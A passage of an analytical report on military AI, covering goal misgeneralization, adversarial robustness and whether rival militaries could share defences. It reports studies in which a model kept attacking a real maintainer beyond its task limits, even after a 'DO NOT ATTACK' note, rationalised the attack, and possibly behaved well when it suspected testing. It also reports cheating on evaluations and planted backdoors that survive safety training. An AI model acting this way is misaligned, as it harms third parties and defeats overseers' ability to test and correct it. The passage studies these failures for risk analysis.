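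In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to this summary, for example stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, running it 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

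With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. An examiner who only questioned Mythos 5 about its limits would probably have passed it.

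The model often justified the attack by concluding, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. They suspect that Mythos 5's training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information to check.

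This fits a broad definition of misalignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats staying within a model's given limits as part of alignment, so a model can be misaligned even while pursuing its assigned task. But nobody has shown that Mythos 5 learned a wrong goal the way the CoinRun agent did.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, which gives some evidence on CNAS's claim about capability. Among OpenAI's models, the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5. But it was only 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, so more capable models are not always worse.

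It is hard to know how much of the later improvement is real. Newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results it received were fake, so it might act differently in a real network. The investigation also relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what causes their behavior. It covers only cybersecurity tasks, so it does not show how a targeting system would behave in battle.

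### How an enemy could reveal a wrong goal

CNAS thinks war may expose hidden misalignment, because friction, deception and rapid change put systems in situations they never encountered in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an experiment that shows how deception in particular could do this. An agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could see the losses. With a helpful partner, nobody could have told that the agent had learned to follow its partner rather than to find the right order.

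An enemy could expose the launcher planner in a similar way. If it discovered that the planner always chases launchers, it could park old, empty ones far from the port. This would meet the three tests for enemy pressure, because the enemy gains from the failure, can cause it cheaply and makes the army fight worse. The army would see the number of destroyed launchers rise while missiles kept hitting the port.

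But the army may misread the problem and retrain the planner to recognise and ignore empty launchers. The planner would then waste fewer missiles and win more battles, and would still strike the remaining launchers during a truce.

### Tools that serve both purposes

Security work might also help with alignment more directly. CNAS writes that many detection methods apply to both problems, since a compromised model and a misaligned one can behave alike. A model with a hidden trigger and a model with a wrong goal both behave normally until particular conditions appear. Some of TrojAI's methods for detecting triggers also reveal false shortcuts that nobody planted, and "go right" is a shortcut of this kind.

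The match is imperfect. Striking a launcher is usually right, so a detector that searches for inputs that cause wrong answers would find nothing unless its designers had already thought of truces, when a strike would be wrong.

Inspecting a model's inner workings has given useful but incomplete warnings. Langosco and colleagues examined the part of the CoinRun agent that estimates future rewards. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. These findings would have warned a developer that the agent had not learned to value the coin, but they would also have suggested that it would stop at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

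Measures that limit damage may carry over better, because they do not depend on knowing why a model misbehaves. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident when its ordinary security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The misconduct had begun three days earlier. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team gets the access a misaligned model would have, such as email and code repositories, and tries to cause harm without being detected. These exercises would also show how much damage an enemy could do through a compromised model.

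### Wrong goals that combat leaves alone

Some wrong goals cause no trouble while the enemy is fighting. Shah and colleagues built a simple game in which an agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Agents trained only on short games, in which monsters were almost always present, went on collecting too many shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on longer games did not, because they had practised playing after the monsters were gone.

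During a war, an army gets thousands of chances to test whether its software can find a launcher, but perhaps only one or two to test how it handles a truce. There may never have been a nuclear crisis to test it in. If an AI planner's goal is wrong only in these rare situations, years of combat could lead people to trust it more without exposing the error.

Enemy deception creates plenty of variety, but often the wrong kind. The CoinRun levels varied in layout, but the agent still learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because without it an agent does not become competent in new environments. Training against camouflage and jamming could therefore turn a planner that would have failed harmlessly outside its exercises into one that hunts launchers well anywhere.

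Misconduct can also help a system score well. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, which found that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. An army that ranked hacking agents by how many networks they entered might favour one that ignored its limits. The army would have a military reason to object only if ignoring those limits harmed it, for example by exposing an operation or angering an ally.

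Training against attacks may leave bad behaviour in place. CNAS's *Off Target* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained language models to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the behaviour survived further safety training, including adversarial training. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by itself.

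Defending a model against an enemy could make it harder to correct. A model that distrusts instructions in the material it reads is better protected against an enemy's hidden commands, but it may also distrust a genuine correction that arrives the same way. Mythos 5, for example, received the words "DO NOT ATTACK" in a summary of its work instead of in its original orders. There is no evidence that such distrust explains what Mythos 5 did. An army could reduce the risk by giving commanders a separate, authenticated channel for corrections.

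Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, compare a misaligned model to an employee who misuses a security clearance. Models already run on American classified networks, so a misaligned one would not have to break in. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to test such models for misconduct, monitor them continuously and limit what they can do, much as they vet staff. They caution that models that misbehave in artificial tests may not do so in use.

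The coin experiment suggests an easy remedy for a wrong goal that someone has thought of. In 20 of every 1,000 exercises, the planner's developers could have the enemy agree to a truce while it still has launchers, and penalise any further strikes. That proportion, two percent, made a large difference in the coin game, though a planner might need more. Developers will find it harder to notice what else always went together in training. They might include truces but leave out the case in which the enemy keeps some launchers to deter a third country, and striking those launchers would bring that country into the war.

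## Can rival militaries share work on robustness?

If one country's software restarts a war by mistake, its enemy suffers too, so the enemy has some reason to want that software to be better. But better software is usually harder to deceive, so an army that has invested in decoys, jamming and other counter-AI measures loses part of that investment whenever its opponent's AI becomes more robust.

In the earlier illustrative model, an attack lowers the brittle system's accuracy by 0.75 but the robust system's by 0.28. If the enemy replaces the brittle system with the robust one, the same attack loses 63 percent of its effect.

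*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that competitors should share certain safety advances that offer little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. The comparison suits some kinds of AI safety but fits robustness badly, because rival militaries, unlike Boeing and Airbus, plan to make each other's systems fail.

### A two-country example

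Suppose two rivals, North and South, use AI to warn them of air attacks. North has a defence that makes such software less likely to raise false alarms and harder to blind. South does not have it. The numbers are invented:

- Each year there is a 2 percent chance that South's software mistakes something harmless for an attack and starts a war that neither country wants. The defence would cut this to 0.5 percent. The war would cost each country 100 units.
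- In a deliberate war, North can blind South's software as long as South lacks the defence. This is worth 20 units to North and costs South 20.

If North gives South the defence, each country saves 1.5 units a year on average from the lower risk of accidental war. North also gives up 20 × w, where w is the chance of a deliberate war that year. North therefore gains from sharing only if

20 × w < 1.5

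which means that w must be below 7.5 percent.

| Chance of a deliberate war (w) | North's net gain from sharing | South's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| 5 percent | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 percent | −0.5 | +3.5 |

South always wants the defence, and wants it most when North is least willing to share it. If South had invented the defence and could not blind North, it would share the defence at any value of w, because it would lose nothing and North's false alarms endanger South too.

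Rival countries can agree to exchange defences even when neither would give one away. Suppose each country can blind the other and each has a defence that the other lacks. If they exchange defences, each loses an attack worth 20 × w, gains protection worth the same, and is left with a net gain of 3 units from the lower risk of accidents on both sides. If South's attack on North is worth only 5 × w, North's net gain is 3 − 15 × w, so North still agrees if w is below 20 percent.

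The example leaves out one benefit of sharing. If South fears that North will blind its sensors, it has a reason to act on the first sign of an attack, while they still work. Taking away North's ability to blind South could therefore make war less likely. But nobody can measure w, and a cautious defence ministry will probably assume it is high.

North might also share its work on natural robustness and keep its work on adversarial robustness to itself. It could share training that helps software recognise flocks of birds, storms and airliners, which would prevent many accidents but might do little against deliberate jamming. That training would not protect South against a third party that forged an attack.

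### Methods, weaknesses, tests and warnings

What a country gains or loses by sharing depends on what it discloses.

| What a country might share | Who gains | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| General defence methods | Both, but especially whoever has the data and computing power to use them | Little, since many are already public |
| A particular weakness in the rival's system | Mainly the rival | The attack, and perhaps how the country found it |
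| Test procedures | Both | Which attacks it expects, if it includes real examples |
| Measures against accidental war | Both, unless one is planning a surprise attack | Some details of how it checks warnings |

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of working with a rival. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. Of the four research areas they assess, they judge methods for verifying claims about AI and shared protocols to be less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. They do not try to weigh the benefits, and they discuss AI safety in general, not weapons.

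Their favourable view of verification probably does not extend to robustness. Inspectors can check how much computing power a data centre used without learning how to fool the models trained there. But a rival's experts could check the robustness of a missile seeker only by attacking it, which would teach them which attacks work.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Arms-control inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that AI has no comparable test that experts everywhere would accept.

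Protocols look more promising. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident, so that countries can compare their records. Armed forces could use something similar in a crisis. A country whose drone fired because of a software error could tell its rival immediately, without describing the image that fooled the drone. The rival might not believe the explanation, but it would be more likely to if the two countries had already agreed on what such a report should contain.

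Test procedures fall in between. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in writing a benchmark together, and more in joint testing, which may require access to the models and the systems that run them. Rivals could therefore agree on rules for testing robustness, such as giving attackers full knowledge of each repair and a fresh budget. Each could then test its own systems in private, though neither would know how honestly the other had tested.

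A country has the least reason to tell a rival about a specific weakness in the rival's systems. If North finds that South's missile seekers cannot recognise a lorry under a net, it will want to cover its lorries with nets and keep the finding secret. But if North finds a signal that makes South's warning software falsely report incoming missiles, a third party might find it too and use it to start a war between North and South. North could then be better off telling South, even though this would reveal that North had been studying South's software.

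Software that warns of attack is therefore the best candidate for sharing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to dominate other countries, says public research has neglected adversarial robustness for detecting military aggression. Countries that trusted their own warning software would depend less on such promises.

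### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and according to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

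The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this case and others, including failed attempts at cooperation, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his argument that cooperation depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. One side can explain a simple device and leave the other to build its own, but a complex device requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's secrets.

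Adversarial training resembles the early locks, since a competent team can follow the published steps using its own data. Adapting a defence to a particular radar is more like the later, complex technology, because the helper would need to know what the radar records and which tricks still fool it. An attacker would want the same information, so the recipient may refuse help even if the helper is sincere.

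The recipient also risks sabotage. North could give South a model with a hidden trigger, and American researchers have found no reliable way to detect triggers in large models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying people who find faults in them. A simpler precaution is for the recipient to take only the idea and write its own software.

The precedent is also limited because a defence against deception helps a missile find its target, whereas a lock on a Soviet warhead did not make the warhead any better at reaching an American city. The closest AI equivalent of the nuclear locks would be a control that stops unauthorised people from using a weapon, and it would not make the rival's decoys any less effective.

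Official contacts are weaker now than when the countries shared some of this technology. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. Strategic competition has since derailed official talks on the subject, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, but experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed reductions.

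### What rivals have already published

Much of the general work on robustness is public, so rivals share it whether or not their governments cooperate. American universities published the standard form of adversarial training, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science published the design for clothing that hides people from detectors, and Germany's Fraunhofer published another camouflage method. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

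Even the Pentagon has published defences. Bruce Draper, who ran DARPA's GARD programme, says in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* that all the programme's research is "open source, public, available to everyone". DARPA's *GARD* page lists a toolbox of attacks and defences for developers, a virtual testbed for evaluators, and a collection of adversarial patches for testing object detectors. IBM, including a team in Ireland, is one of the toolbox's main developers.

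Draper's reasons concern civilians as much as soldiers. He says an enemy could paralyse a city by making its self-driving cars crash, so defending only military systems would not be enough. He doubts that any defence will stay perfect, and hopes that a large community using the same tools will spread each new defence quickly. Chinese and Russian developers can also download the tools, but publishing them still makes sense for a country that depends on AI more than its rivals do, because it has more to protect.

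In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Draper said that GARD was "taking a page from cryptography". Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can look for faults, and keep only the keys secret. The comparison is a good argument for open testing, but a model has no equivalent of a key, which a user can replace within seconds if it leaks. An army may need weeks to retrain a model with a known weakness, and the new version may have the same weakness.

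This helps explain why DARPA treats SABER, its programme for attacking whole battlefield systems, so differently from GARD. DARPA told one SABER applicant that even US permanent residents could take part only in work that was neither classified nor controlled. The two policies are consistent because GARD published methods anyone could apply, while SABER may reveal how to stop a particular American vehicle.

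Secrecy does not always keep a rival from learning how an army's software works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, directed mainly at Ukraine and Europe, that stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers then spent several days working out how the system was built. An army that shares nothing may still face an enemy who knows its software well, and it gives up the help of outside researchers who might have found the faults first.

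### When both sides use the same model

Rivals may also end up using the same model. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles during the strikes on Iran. Anthropic later found that a user with links to Iran had used Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces in the region.

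The user had Claude help build software that compiled targeting handbooks from public information. The same account developed software for Iranian state systems, which suggests a connection to the government. Anthropic does not say that the user belonged to the armed forces, and it describes no attack based on the handbooks. It banned the account and informed the authorities. The case shows that one company's models can be used on both sides of a war, though it does not show that both sides used the same version of Claude at the same time.

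When a company makes a commercial model harder to fool, it improves the model for every military that uses it, including hostile ones it hasn't yet found and banned. Rival militaries that use the same model also share its faults. Suppose American testers discover a hidden instruction that makes the model leave enemy units out of its summaries, and they know Iran uses it too. If they tell the company, it can protect both countries. If they keep quiet, they can use the trick against Iran, but Iran may find it and use it against them. The country that relies on the model more has more to lose by keeping quiet, and here that is almost certainly the United States.

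The company doesn't get to make this choice with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A China-based user with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had Claude help write software for planning jamming and attacks on air defences, including against targets in Taiwan. The user also connected the software to a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the account, but it could not switch off that model.

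Weaknesses spread more easily than defences in open-weight models. Everyone who downloads a model gets its faults immediately, but a repair helps only those who install it. An enemy can also practise attacks on an identical copy with full knowledge of how it works. An army can retrain its copy to make it different, but attacks that work on one model often work on related models.

Using the same model could also make an accidental war more likely. Suppose each side's software has a 1 percent chance of misreading an ambiguous event as preparation for an attack. If the errors are independent, both sides will misread it one time in 10,000. If both use the same model and see similar data, the chance could approach one in 100. One side would then be less likely to stay calm and make up for the other's mistake. Using different models would reduce this danger but give developers more faults to find.

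### Would a more robust enemy hit fewer civilians?

One humane argument for sharing defences, even in wartime, is that an enemy whose AI is harder to fool may be less likely to hit the wrong target, and the people spared could be on one's own side. The table shows an invented case in which an enemy fires 100 missiles at vehicles.

| What the missiles hit | Brittle software | Robust software |
|---|---|---|
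| Military vehicles | 40 | 75 |
| Decoys | 40 | 15 |
| Civilian vehicles | 20 | 10 |

The argument is right about civilians, since robust software halves the number of civilian vehicles hit. But the defending army loses 35 more of its own vehicles, and perhaps the ability to protect the town behind it. Few governments would accept that exchange. The benefit also depends on the enemy's aims, because an enemy that targets civilians would use better software to hit more of them.

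An enemy can also have software that recognises objects well but does too little to avoid harming civilians. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that leading commercial models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians.

A government that wants to protect its people can give the enemy narrower help, such as the radar signatures of its airliners and hospital ships, or the coordinates of its schools and hospitals. This would reduce the number of civilians hit without making its tanks much easier to find. The signatures would also help anyone who wanted to disguise a bomber as an airliner, so the enemy might not trust them. And coordinates protect a building only if the enemy checks them. The school at Minab was hit even though information about it was public.
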